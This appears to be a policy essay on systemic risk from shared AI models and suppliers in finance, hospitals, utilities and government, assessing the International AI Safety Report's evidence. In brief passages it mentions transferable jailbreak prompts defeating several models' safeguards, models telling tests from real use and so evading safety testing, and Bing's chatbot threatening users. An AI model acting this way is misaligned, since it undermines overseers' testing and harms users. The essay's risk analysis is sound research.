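Firms' decisions can be correlated even when a human approves each one. If a hundred portfolio managers ask the same model to summarise a company's results and it gives them all the same negative summary, many may decide to sell, and each sale would count as a human decision. The size of this effect depends on how often managers check the summary against other sources. A count of autonomous systems does not capture this effect, which probably involves far more money today than the systems to which 5% of managers have handed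 some authority.

Financial firms are also beginning to use AI to make decisions as well as support them. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) includes an account of British finance in which many firms are considering how to build AI into live, core processes. Lagarde said that AI agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. Seven in ten EU securities firms expect to increase their investment in AI.

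### What European authorities have concluded

In the same month as the interim edition, ECB staff published *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that operational risk may increase if suppliers are concentrated, and that herding and market correlation may increase if adoption is widespread.

Cecchetti and colleagues gave a fuller account for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They compared 11 existing features of AI with five known sources of systemic risk in finance, such as debt and assets that are hard to sell quickly. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five. Concentration among suppliers and uniformity among models each contribute to four, and the committee ranks them second and third in importance.

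The comparison does not measure how strong any of these risks is, and Cecchetti and colleagues note that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four. They also say it is too early to tell what AI might bring. Their report is not fully independent support for the International AI Safety Report, because it uses that report's definition of AI and draws on it for the list of features.

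The committee adds evidence that uniformity is an old problem. Four companies already have more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems, and risk managers everywhere learn the same theory from the same textbooks. Fast automated trading has also caused several "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes. So far, prices have recovered quickly and only a few institutions have suffered. The committee is concerned that AI could bring similar speed to parts of finance that still react slowly.

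The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), which draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper reports that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and warns that the same technology could expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

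An outage or a security flaw can affect firms that share a supplier whatever they use its model for, but synchronised selling requires them to use the same model for the same kind of decision. If a bank uses a model to detect fraud and a fund uses it to choose shares, the model's advice will not make both sell the same asset, because only the fund uses it to invest. Figures on how many firms share a supplier therefore give an upper limit on the risk of synchronised selling. A better measure would show how many firms use the same model for the same investment or lending decision, and how much money depends on that decision.

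The surveys in the ECB paper are far from that. About 20% of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, up by about 6.5 percentage points in a year, and American surveys find more use in finance than in manufacturing. The surveys use different definitions, populations and questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. The paper also cites Anthropic data in which people handed over the whole task in 39% of task-oriented conversations on Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27% in January. Those conversations cover every kind of work, so they do not show how many banks let a model make a loan or a trade. The paper calls for better data on how firms use AI.

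A bank can also be exposed through its customers. If AI ruins the business of many companies in one industry, the banks that lent to them lose money at the same time, whatever software those banks use.

For now, the ECB's leaders put more emphasis on cyberattacks and dependence on outside providers than on herding. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that growing cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers amplify operational risk. Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

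Europe has already suddenly lost access to advanced AI models. In June 2026, US restrictions led the provider of two such models to suspend access. One became available again weeks later, while the other remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted, as The Brussels Times reported from Lagarde's speech.

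## Health care, utilities and public services: how dependent they are

According to the January 2025 edition, critical sectors increasingly rely on AI, and a few companies' models underlie many of their applications. Surveys of American hospitals now support the claim of growing reliance. The claim about a few companies' models is harder to check, because the surveys record which company built a tool, not which model it uses. For electricity, water and transport, there is little published evidence on either claim.

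### What hospitals use AI for

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The finding is based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to an annual survey, weighted to represent hospitals nationally. The paper counts language models such as GPT-4 and products that run on them as generative AI, which is close to what the International AI Safety Report calls general-purpose AI. Fewer hospitals, 69%, used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, but much of that software does only one job.

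The share of hospitals with generative AI working inside their record systems slightly less than doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), to 61% in 2025. Richwine and her co-authors report that the use of generative AI more than doubled, from 32%, but the two surveys they compare asked different questions, and the 2024 figure counts only generative AI inside the record system. In a much smaller 2026 survey of 120 health systems, 75% used at least one AI application of any kind, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

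The table gives the 2025 figures for the most common generative uses, with what staff could do if the tool stopped.

| Task | Share of hospitals | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from a recorded conversation with a patient | 73% | Doctors type or dictate |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% | Staff code by hand, and bills go out later |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% | Staff write the replies |
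| Writing discharge summaries | 34% | Doctors write them |
| Summarising records when nurses change shifts | 33% | Nurses read the records |
| Answering patients through a chatbot | 32% | Patients phone |
| Preparing requests for an insurer's approval | 30% | Staff fill in forms, and treatment may wait |

None of these tasks involves running a machine, and most hospitals did all of them without generative AI as recently as 2024. The survey covered what hospitals use but not how long they could manage without it.

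The survey found that 54% of hospitals use AI to support clinical decisions. It doesn't separate generative from predictive AI for this task, so the number of hospitals that use a language model to help choose treatments is unknown.

### One vendor's choice of model

Most of a hospital's work passes through its electronic health record, the software that holds notes, test results and prescriptions. In the 2024 survey, Epic supplied 52.3% of hospitals, Oracle 19.9%, Meditech 15.8% and CPSI 6.6%. Two hospitals picked at random therefore had about a 34% chance of using the same record vendor, more than twice the chance that two businesses use the same cloud provider.

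Hospitals that used generative AI were even more concentrated among a few record-system vendors. In 2024, 48.8% of Epic's hospitals had it in their record system, compared with 15.6% of Oracle's and 14.3% of Meditech's. Epic's customers so made up about 81% of all the hospitals using it, and two of those hospitals picked at random would have the same vendor about two times in three. This concentration has probably eased as other vendors' customers caught up. But Epic has kept growing. It claims that more than 3,700 hospitals have its software and more than 85% of its customers use its AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

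In April 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that Epic would build OpenAI's models into its record system through Microsoft's Azure cloud. UC San Diego Health was among the first customers, and a later test there shows how much the vendor decides. In August and September 2024, ten doctors tried Epic's tool for summarising patients' notes (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*). The tool still ran the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March 2023. It could handle only 8,192 tokens, the units of text that models process, so some summaries left out most of a patient's notes. Every site got the same prompt, although an emergency doctor and a family doctor need different things from a summary.

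The doctors liked many of the summaries, but their comments on 147 of them also mentioned missing information 46 times and wrong or invented information five times. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the notes recorded it as severe. Ten doctors at one health system are too few to give a reliable error rate, but Kahl and colleagues expected similar results at other hospitals because the prompt was standard.

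A hospital in this position can switch the tool off, but it can't swap the model or rewrite the prompt, as Epic can. If Epic moved the tool to a new model, the summaries would change at every hospital that used the tool. The change could fix an old fault or introduce a new one at all of them at once. A dissatisfied hospital also can't easily leave. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) argues that prohibitive switching costs help to entrench Epic, and that its dominance threatens the long-term resilience of American health care.

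Epic's customers also use AI from other companies. Of the hospitals with generative AI in 2025, 61% had tools from their record vendor and 85% had tools from other companies. Sources varied by task. Among hospitals that used AI for discharge summaries, 67% got it only from their record vendor, whereas 83% of those with patient chatbots got them only from elsewhere.

Outside suppliers can be concentrated too. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, studied software that drafts notes from conversations with patients. Epic's marketplace listed 12 such products in June 2025, but three of them (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) accounted for over 80% of the installations at Epic hospitals. Products from different suppliers may also rely on the same cloud service. Microsoft hosts its own note-taking AI on Azure, according to its *AI solutions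 optimized for Epic*. A hospital that uses Microsoft for notes and Epic for summaries has two suppliers, but an Azure outage could stop both products.

Even a tool that a hospital builds itself may depend on the same companies. About 29% of the hospitals with generative AI had developed some of it in-house, which Richwine and her co-authors think mostly means adapting commercial models. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital whose own chatbot sends its requests to OpenAI's models on Azure. Hospitals can run models independently, but doing so is expensive. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Belgian hospital that also uses Epic, spent about $400,000 on a server that can run the largest open-weight models on site. Half of American hospitals have fewer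 than 100 beds, and few of those are likely to spend that much.

No published survey shows how hospitals divide among foundation models. Epic's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions only "language models, like GPT-4". Record vendors' market shares give some idea of how often hospitals might depend on the same model. If each vendor used one model and no two vendors used the same one, two randomly chosen hospitals would share a model 34% of the time. If only Epic and Oracle used the same one, that would rise to 55%. The chance would be lower if a vendor spread its tools over several models.

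### Two failures of ordinary software

Researchers have measured what happens when hospitals lose shared software, though not yet with AI. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found network disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 American hospitals in its data on the day of the faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024. Of the nearly 1,100 internet-based services it examined, it classed 239 (about 22%) as directly involved in patient care.

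The study links the disruptions to the update by their timing, so some of the 759 hospitals may have had unrelated problems. It could also miss computers that don't offer a service over the internet, such as those on the wards. Many such computers crashed. Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, had 45,000 computers crash and moved its staff to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. The study's counts of disrupted services don't measure harm to patients.

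The attack on Change Healthcare lasted much longer and affected hospitals whose own computers were still working. Change is a clearinghouse, a company that passes claims, payments and coverage checks between insurers and care providers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three American patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*. On 21 February 2024, a ransomware group called ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of its systems.

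When a patient brings in a prescription, the pharmacist checks electronically what the insurer will pay. With Change down, many pharmacists got no answer. They had the drug but could only charge the full price, hand it over on trust or ask the patient to come back. A patient who couldn't afford the full price might go without the medicine because of a fault at a company they had never heard of.

The attack's slower effect was on hospitals' finances. A hospital that cannot send claims does not get paid, but it still has to pay its nurses. If it has $30 million in reserve and is short by $1 million a day, it runs out of money in 30 days. The American Hospital Association (2024) surveyed hospitals 17 to 20 days after the attack and reported that 94% had suffered financially and more than 80% had cash-flow problems. Of those with cash-flow problems, nearly 60% put the effect on revenue at $1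 million a day or more, which is about half of all the hospitals that answered.

Patients were affected at 74% of the hospitals, and nearly 40% reported that patients had difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were late. These figures probably overstate the national effect, because only about one in six hospitals answered (nearly 1,000), and the worst affected had the most reason to. The association also represents hospitals and was arguing that they needed help. Even so, *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) reports that the response cost $2.4 billion in total.

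Competing clearinghouses existed but were little help in the short run. In the same survey, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*, 67% of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to switch clearinghouses. Workarounds were only somewhat successful at 81% of hospitals and unsuccessful at 11%. The American Hospital Association later noted that the harm depended on a hospital's cash reserves and on whether it had a backup vendor.

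A failure at one hospital can also strain others nearby, as patients go there instead. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments that were not attacked but were next to a health system under a month-long attack. Their visits rose 15%, from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. More ambulances came, people waited longer and more left without being seen. If the two departments had depended on the same failed software, they would have had less capacity just as the extra patients arrived.

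### How far the precedents apply to AI

Change Healthcare is close to a textbook single point of failure, and some of what happened there could easily happen again with AI. Hospitals could depend on a model through a vendor without having chosen that model. As with clearinghouses, they could find that a rival supplier can't help unless someone has already set up a connection to it.

A hospital can do most of what its AI does without anyone else's cooperation. For example, a doctor can type a discharge summary. But staff can't send a claim to an insurer's computer if the connection to it is gone. Replacing a claims clearinghouse means re-establishing links with insurers, while replacing a model mainly means testing the product again, provided the vendor is willing to switch.

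The length of an outage matters at least as much. Suppose a hospital sends insurers 200 approval requests a day, all prepared by AI, and its remaining staff could prepare only 50 by hand. A one-day outage leaves 150 requests waiting, which the AI can clear when it returns. A three-week outage leaves 3,150, many of them for patients whose treatment cannot start. The large AI outages so far have lasted hours, but the US restrictions of June 2026 cut some customers off from a model for weeks, which is closer to what happened with Change Healthcare.

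Hospitals are also using AI in the payment chain that the Change Healthcare outage interrupted, with 45% using it for billing codes and 30% for approval requests. Unlike an outage, a fault there could go unnoticed at first. If an update made a popular model choose a slightly wrong code for a common operation, claims would still go out on time, but weeks later insurers would start rejecting them from many hospitals at once.

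### Electricity, water, transport and government

The effect of an AI outage at a power station or waterworks depends heavily on whether the AI advises people or controls equipment. An advisory system might search manuals or suggest which pump to inspect. Operators can ignore its suggestions, and losing it slows their work. But if a system that opens valves itself fails, the equipment needs another controller or a safe way to stop, possibly within seconds. The distinction can be unclear in practice, because an operator who approves every suggestion without reading it has handed control to the AI.

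The documented uses of general-purpose AI are mostly advisory. In November 2024, the utility PG&E announced that it would use a generative AI tool to help staff search technical documents at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California. An outage of such a tool would slow engineers down but not affect the reactors. A wrong answer could matter more if an engineer acted on it without checking the document.

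Section 2.3.3 of the January 2025 edition describes no case of a general-purpose model controlling a power grid, a waterworks or a railway, and it gives no adoption figures for any of them. There is no obvious equivalent of the hospital survey for those industries, and its results can't safely be applied to them. Elsewhere, the same edition cites American data showing that 18.1% of businesses in the information sector used some kind of AI, compared with 1.4% in construction and agriculture, but these figures don't show how many water companies use it.

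Transport does use AI to control equipment, in driverless cars, but developers build those systems for driving. The cars still show how a failure in one sector can disrupt another. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars can cross a junction with dead lights but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late. The cars' software had not crashed, but the power cut caused the same problem for every car on the same evening, and there were too few remote staff to help them all.

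Governments publish more about their AI than utilities do. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI for 2024, up from 32 the year before. In a count like this, a chatbot for 50,000 officials and a trial with five of them would each count as one use. The count also doesn't show whether a model outage would delay a benefit payment or only a draft letter.

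## The evidence the reports cited and how strong they judged it

Bengio and his co-writers described the danger of shared AI suppliers in 2024 and early 2025, before the hospital surveys that now give the best adoption figures had appeared. They based their claims about failures on a policy brief, a survey of computer faults, a set of interviews with banks and a few articles on security and reliability. They were much more confident about the market than about what would happen if part of it failed.

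### How the argument changed between editions

| | Interim edition, May 2024 | January 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Critical sectors named | Finance, cybersecurity and defence | Finance, health care and cybersecurity |
| Examples of failure | An attack on an AI API; banks that make the same choices | A security flaw in a dominant model |
| Evidence gap | None stated | No established way to model the impact |

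The interim edition stated the risk more confidently than the other edition. In its summary of the subject, Bengio stated as fact that critical sectors' widespread adoption of a few models "creates systemic risk", and counted defence and cybersecurity among those sectors. The body text described such risks in defence or cybersecurity only as a possibility, one that "could potentially arise" if similar systems are widely deployed there.

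Several claims had become more modest by January 2025. The interim edition put the cost of developing a leading system at "hundreds of millions, or even billions of US dollars", and the January edition dropped "or even billions". The interim edition also warned that AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before, but in January Bengio wrote only that a few companies would probably dominate decisions about AI.

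The change of examples matters more, because each example needs different evidence. The interim edition cited nothing for its example of an attack on an API. For its example about banks, it cited Daníelsson and his co-authors, as well as OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which it marked with an asterisk as an AI company source. The January edition replaced both examples with the security flaw. This removed the scenario with the best-developed theory behind it, so the argument then depended on evidence about flaws in models.

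### Agreement about the market, a gap about failures

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 called it a consensus that the market for general-purpose AI is highly concentrated, and said this consensus had held since the interim edition. The interim edition's section on the subject asserts that a few companies hold the market power, but does not use the word "consensus". Neither section specifies who agrees. The claim still had reasonable support, even without market shares for the models, because the January edition could draw on a report by the UK's competition authority, economists' work on barriers to entry and the figures for cloud computing.

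They judged the evidence on failures very differently. They found "little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI" and no established method for modelling the impact, and said comprehensive data on where the vulnerabilities lie were still emerging. This amounts to saying that nobody knows how large the risk is, not that it is small. The same edition reports that expert views on losing control of AI range from implausible within the next several years to likely. It gives no probability or range of expert opinion for single points of failure.

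In the executive summary, Bengio warns that a bug in a widely used system could cause simultaneous failures "on a broad scale" but does not mention the lack of research. The summary does include such caveats for some other risks: reliable statistics on AI-generated fake content are lacking, evidence on the manipulation of public opinion is limited, and researchers have found no widespread privacy violations.

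Part of the gap is common to the whole field. According to the same summary, the best available methods for managing AI risks often lack the quantitative estimates that engineers have in other safety-critical fields. But cascades between sectors are especially hard to estimate, and a small example shows why. Suppose an AI outage directly stops 10% of the normal work in each of three sectors, and each sector also loses a fraction a of whatever each of the other two has lost. The total loss in each sector, x, is then

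x = 0.1 + 2ax, so x = 0.1 / (1 − 2a)

| Dependence on each other sector (a) | Total loss in each sector (x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 100% |

The algebra is easy, but the answer depends heavily on the value of a. A researcher who guessed 0.4 when the true value was 0.2 would overstate the damage threefold, and one who guessed 0.2 when it was 0.45 would mistake a collapse for a limited disruption. The value also changes with time, since a hospital may need nothing from its bank in the first hour of an outage and a great deal by the second week.

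The January edition points to one line of progress, statistical methods for measuring how reliable AI systems are, and cites a 2023 article by Hong and colleagues in the journal *Quality Engineering*. It adds that such methods are few and not widely adopted. Even if everyone adopted them, measuring one system's reliability would show how often the outage is likely to happen but would not give a value for a.

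### The sources behind the failure claims

The January report commits to citing only high-quality sources, though not all are peer-reviewed. The signs of quality it lists include an original contribution, a fair discussion of possible objections, clearly described methods and openly stated limitations. The sources for the claims about single points of failure vary considerably by these standards, and some address a different question.

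The first is *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023), a policy brief by Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The January edition cites the brief when describing dominant models as the backbone of many applications in critical sectors, which creates the potential for "significant vulnerabilities". Maham and Küspert contrast the handful of developers with the fast-growing number of products. One list of applications built on general-purpose models grew from 300 in January 2023 to more than 800 by July. Even after fine-tuning, these products keep structural parts of the underlying model, so the companies that sell them cannot fully manage the risks they inherit. One model's shortcomings could therefore affect thousands of applications.

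This is a sound argument about how companies build AI products, but the brief doesn't count how many products suffered from the same fault. Its larger accidents are hypothetical: a power cut if a model helps manage an electricity grid, or a financial crash if models automate decisions in markets. Maham and Küspert acknowledge that general-purpose models "have not yet been deployed on critical large-scale real-world setups", so they had to extrapolate from incidents such as the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to its users, which are very different from a blackout. Critical sectors may well have been using the models more heavily by the time the January edition's writing period ended, 17 months after the brief came out. But the brief is an odd source to cite for that, because it said they were not yet doing so on a large scale.

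The brief's best evidence of a shared flaw concerns bias. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung reports a Bloomberg comparison between pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, and the American workforce. Women are 39% of doctors but appeared in only 7% of the pictures of doctors, and they are 34% of judges but appeared in only 3% of the pictures of judges. Any product that used the model without correcting for this would probably have had a similar bias, whichever company sold it. This is a real example of one flaw reaching many users, although it did not interrupt anyone's service. The interim edition also mentioned biases in Stable Diffusion, but the January edition's section on concentration does not.

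The January edition cites *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) to support its central claim, that flaws in widely adopted systems could lead to simultaneous failures across several industries. The survey reviewed 160 papers and software repositories from 2001 to 2024 and sorted the failures into six layers, from the service that users see down to the hardware. Failures in the top layer alone can come from wrongly formatted data, programming mistakes, an outdated model, network congestion or attacks.

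Yu and colleagues also reviewed fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest can keep working. They asked which failures are common, which faults existing tools can simulate, and how much the simulated faults differ from real failures. Their comparison of AI services with ordinary cloud services is relevant to concentration because AI suppliers have an additional way to fail. Power cuts and network faults can stop both kinds of service, but a failed GPU may hardly affect an ordinary cloud service and can seriously reduce an AI system's performance.

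All of this is good evidence that AI systems fail, and for many reasons, but it gives almost no support to the claim that such failures would spread across industries. The survey studies AI systems, and none of its three research questions concerns the organisations that depend on them, such as hospitals and banks.

The report cites two more sources for the claim that a security flaw exposes banks and government agencies to coordinated attack. One is a 2021 journal article about new cybersecurity risks and the use of AI to defend against them. It came out a year before ChatGPT, so it cannot show that banks and agencies share one of today's dominant models.

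The other is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* (2024), which draws on 42 interviews and gives useful evidence of dependence. Many financial institutions, large and small, bought at least some of their AI for cybersecurity or fraud detection from outside companies. Many also said that some of it came from a "fourth party", meaning a supplier to their supplier, as with the bank and the hospital in the earlier example. The interviews cannot show how often many banks shared the same fourth party.

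The U.S. Department of the Treasury found firms more cautious about generative AI than the argument about critical sectors would suggest. Firms described the models as very costly to put in place and very difficult to validate for work that needs high assurance. Many were starting with low-risk uses, such as tools that help programmers write code, and some small institutions did not seem to use generative AI at all. Most of the others avoided the public APIs and ran a model in their own section of a cloud provider's network. This protects a bank from an outage of the public API, but not from the model's flaws or a failure of the cloud region.

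The banks' experience of attacks also differed from the scenario. Most of their representatives said that successful AI-related attacks had so far mainly involved social engineering and false identities, in which criminals deceive people rather than break into a model. But a footnote in the Treasury document contains one piece of evidence that fits the scenario better. It notes that researchers had used carefully written prompts to get past the safeguards of the major models, and cites a study by Zou and colleagues of attacks that are "universal and transferable". A transferable attack also works on models other than the one it was developed on. If the same text defeats several companies' safeguards, an attacker can reuse it against customers of different suppliers, although getting a chatbot to ignore its rules is still much easier than stealing money from a bank.

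The January edition states that data on vulnerabilities were still emerging, citing a 2021 working paper on vulnerability disclosure by Grotto and Dempsey of Stanford University. The paper can show that the data were poor in 2021, but it is weak evidence of their state at the end of 2024.

### Research under another name

The finding of "little research" partly reflects a difference in terminology. Most scenarios in both editions involve a common cause rather than a single point of failure, and several researchers had studied common causes under the name "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan published their proof about hiring algorithms in 2021, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues published their measure of shared failures a year later. The January edition cites neither study for its claims about failures, although Rishi Bommasani was in the writing group for both editions. It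 also no longer cites Daníelsson and his co-authors for those claims.

With those studies included, the January edition could have made a more precise judgement. There was some theoretical and experimental evidence that shared algorithms produce shared errors. There was much less evidence on how an error or outage in an AI system would spread between sectors, and the edition assessed that point fairly. Later research has mostly added to the evidence on shared errors. The studies of hundreds of language models since 2025 measured how often models make the same mistake, but none measured how a failure in one sector affects another, such as how a hospital is affected when its bank's model fails.

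### Real failures the writers could have used

The sections on concentration in both editions, and the January executive summary, offer scenarios but describe no real outages. Yet three kinds of precedent were available before the January edition's cut-off date of 5 December 2024.

Yu and colleagues, whom the report cites, note in their introduction that ChatGPT had 173 outages in 2023, about one every two days, and that users felt the effects for as long as 427 minutes (about seven hours). The harms they mention are a worse experience for users and financial losses. Some of these outages may not have affected other companies' products, since ChatGPT can fail while OpenAI's API keeps working.

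It would be tempting to treat 173 outages without a known catastrophe as evidence that the danger is slight. Suppose that none of them seriously disrupted a critical sector, and that each had the same independent chance, p, of doing so. The chance of getting through all 173 is

(1 − p)¹⁷³

which falls below 5% once p is above about 1.7%. A statistician could therefore rule out a higher value with reasonable confidence, but not a lower one, and at 1.7% there would be about three serious disruptions in a year with as many outages. The calculation also applies only to 2023, when few organisations can have had much that mattered running on ChatGPT.

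The other two precedents, the attack on Change Healthcare and the faulty CrowdStrike update, each disrupted many hospitals at once, but neither involved general-purpose AI. The attack began three months before the interim edition came out. The update followed in July 2024, too late for the interim edition but four and a half months before the next edition's cut-off.

The International AI Safety Report is about general-purpose AI, which was a reason to leave out cases involving a claims clearinghouse or a set of attack-detection rules. But in the January edition's introduction, Bengio says that evidence about narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones, appears throughout where it is relevant. The CrowdStrike case was arguably as relevant to the claim about simultaneous failures as much of the evidence on narrow AI was to other claims. Citing it would have replaced a hypothetical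 third step with an analogy that readers could check, including the ways in which it fails. None of the three precedents would have shown that an AI model can bring down several sectors.

### What happened in February 2026

After extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second full edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out the section on concentration. Bengio writes in the foreword that they wanted to complement other assessments and expected careful analysis to be especially valuable where uncertainty is high.

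The 2026 edition notes in a footnote that the January 2025 edition also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The January edition had six sections on systemic risks. Only the labour market section has a direct successor in 2026, alongside a new section on human autonomy. The footnote names three of the five dropped topics and omits market concentration and the global divide in AI research. The omission probably means little in itself, because "such as" introduces examples, but the 2026 edition gives no reason for dropping market concentration.

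The report's new focus on the frontier could explain why it dropped its section on this subject. A single point of failure arises when many organisations depend on the same model. An old, mediocre model that every hospital uses could cause one as easily as the most advanced model, so the subject would not belong in a report about the frontier. But this doesn't explain why the report kept its section on employment, where the effects also depend heavily on how many businesses adopt AI.

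The passage about complementing other assessments also doesn't make clear where the subject went. It lists human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy among the broader concerns that others cover. Another foreword, by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, includes "concentration of power" among the challenges that the edition reviews, but no section has that title. The phrase also suggests companies' influence over decisions more than many customers losing service at once.

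Bengio and colleagues do not find that the risk had fallen, and some of their evidence suggests that it had grown. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and the technology had spread faster than the personal computer did, though weekly users are a poor guide to what hospitals and utilities depend on. Reliable safety testing before release had also become harder, because models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. If testers miss a dangerous behaviour as a result, every customer receives a model that has it.

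Parts of the argument remain elsewhere in the edition, including the short passage on reliance on a few models. Section 3.5, on building societal resilience, gives Hurricane Sandy as an example of cascading disruption. When the storm hit New York and New Jersey in October 2012, many petrol stations had fuel but no electricity to pump it, and NYU Langone, a large Manhattan hospital, had to evacuate its patients after its backup power failed.

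Sandy is good evidence for the fourth step of the argument, that a failure in one sector can cause harm in the next. The harm depended on local details, such as whether a petrol station had a generator and could keep selling fuel. Sandy is not evidence for the third step, because the storm damaged many systems directly and in one region. A fault in a shared model would reach customers in many countries but leave their buildings, power lines and staff unharmed, which should make recovery easier in most cases.

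### Warning of a risk before the evidence is in

One criticism of the reports' approach is that a scenario can gain authority simply by appearing in them. A policy brief may describe a hypothetical failure, an international panel may cite the brief, and later writers may cite the panel, all without anyone adding evidence. The European Systemic Risk Board's committee, for example, drew on the International AI Safety Report for its list of AI's features. The security scenario in section 2.3.3 is open to this criticism because its two citations appear to support it but provide little evidence.

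The writers have a reasonable defence, because the UK government's terms required them to summarise existing research and did not allow them to survey banks themselves. Bengio also says in the January edition that it often offers no confident view, and that it identifies gaps in the hope of prompting further research. Section 2.3.3 states its gap openly, about a page after the scenarios.

Both full editions call their broader answer the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, they may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared. Readers therefore need to hear about a risk while it is still uncertain. The argument is strongest for risks that can appear suddenly. Bengio cites students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

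Dependence on a supplier is less like that, because it builds up one contract at a time and anyone with the power to ask about the contracts can count them. Some of the missing evidence could therefore be collected now, without waiting for a disaster or a new generation of models. For example, the annual survey of American hospitals could ask which model each AI tool runs on.

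## Ways to reduce the risk and what each leaves exposed

Section 2.3.3 of the January 2025 edition lists technical standards, audits and reporting as ways to reduce the risk from shared AI models. The report notes that each has drawbacks, and warns that large companies tend to buy the small rivals that could have given customers more choice.

These measures make a model less likely to fail, but they don't reduce anyone's dependence on it. If twenty hospitals share a system that is down for 88 hours a year and an audit leads the developer to halve that, all twenty still lose the system at the same time, for 44 hours a year. To keep working during an outage, a hospital needs a second supplier, a model of its own, or staff who can do the job by hand.

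### Standards, audits and reporting

A technical standard sets out what a developer should check and document, and an auditor checks whether the developer did so. For example, auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Reporting helps most with flaws too rare for one customer to notice, such as an allergy missing from one discharge summary in 5,000.

Much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the developer's size. A $5 million audit costs $5 per user for a company with one million users, but five cents per user for a company with 100 million. Strict rules can therefore favour the companies that already lead. Regulators can exempt small developers, but then those developers' customers get less assurance. And if every developer prepares for the same test, the faults it misses may remain in every model.

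British financial firms already rely heavily on their suppliers' assurances, according to a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey described in Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of such systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation after an outage, but it doesn't keep services such as card payments running during one.

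### Backup suppliers

A customer with two suppliers loses service only when both are down. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, that happens 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Engineers who work on reliability rarely trust such a figure, because some events stop both. Let p be the probability that a supplier is down, and b the share of its failures that also hit the other one. The probability of losing both is then about

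bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If p is 1% and b is 10%, the result is about 0.108%, eleven times the figure for independent suppliers.

| Share of failures that hit both (b) | Time without either supplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53 minutes a year |
| 1% | 1.7 hours a year |
| 10% | 9.5 hours a year |
| 50% | 44 hours a year |
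| 100% | 88 hours a year |

When shared failures cause 10% of each supplier's downtime (b = 10%), a backup is still well worth having because it removes almost 90% of the downtime. Shared failures cause nearly all of what remains, so a third supplier exposed to the same events would cut downtime by only another 42 minutes a year, while halving b would cut it by more than four hours.

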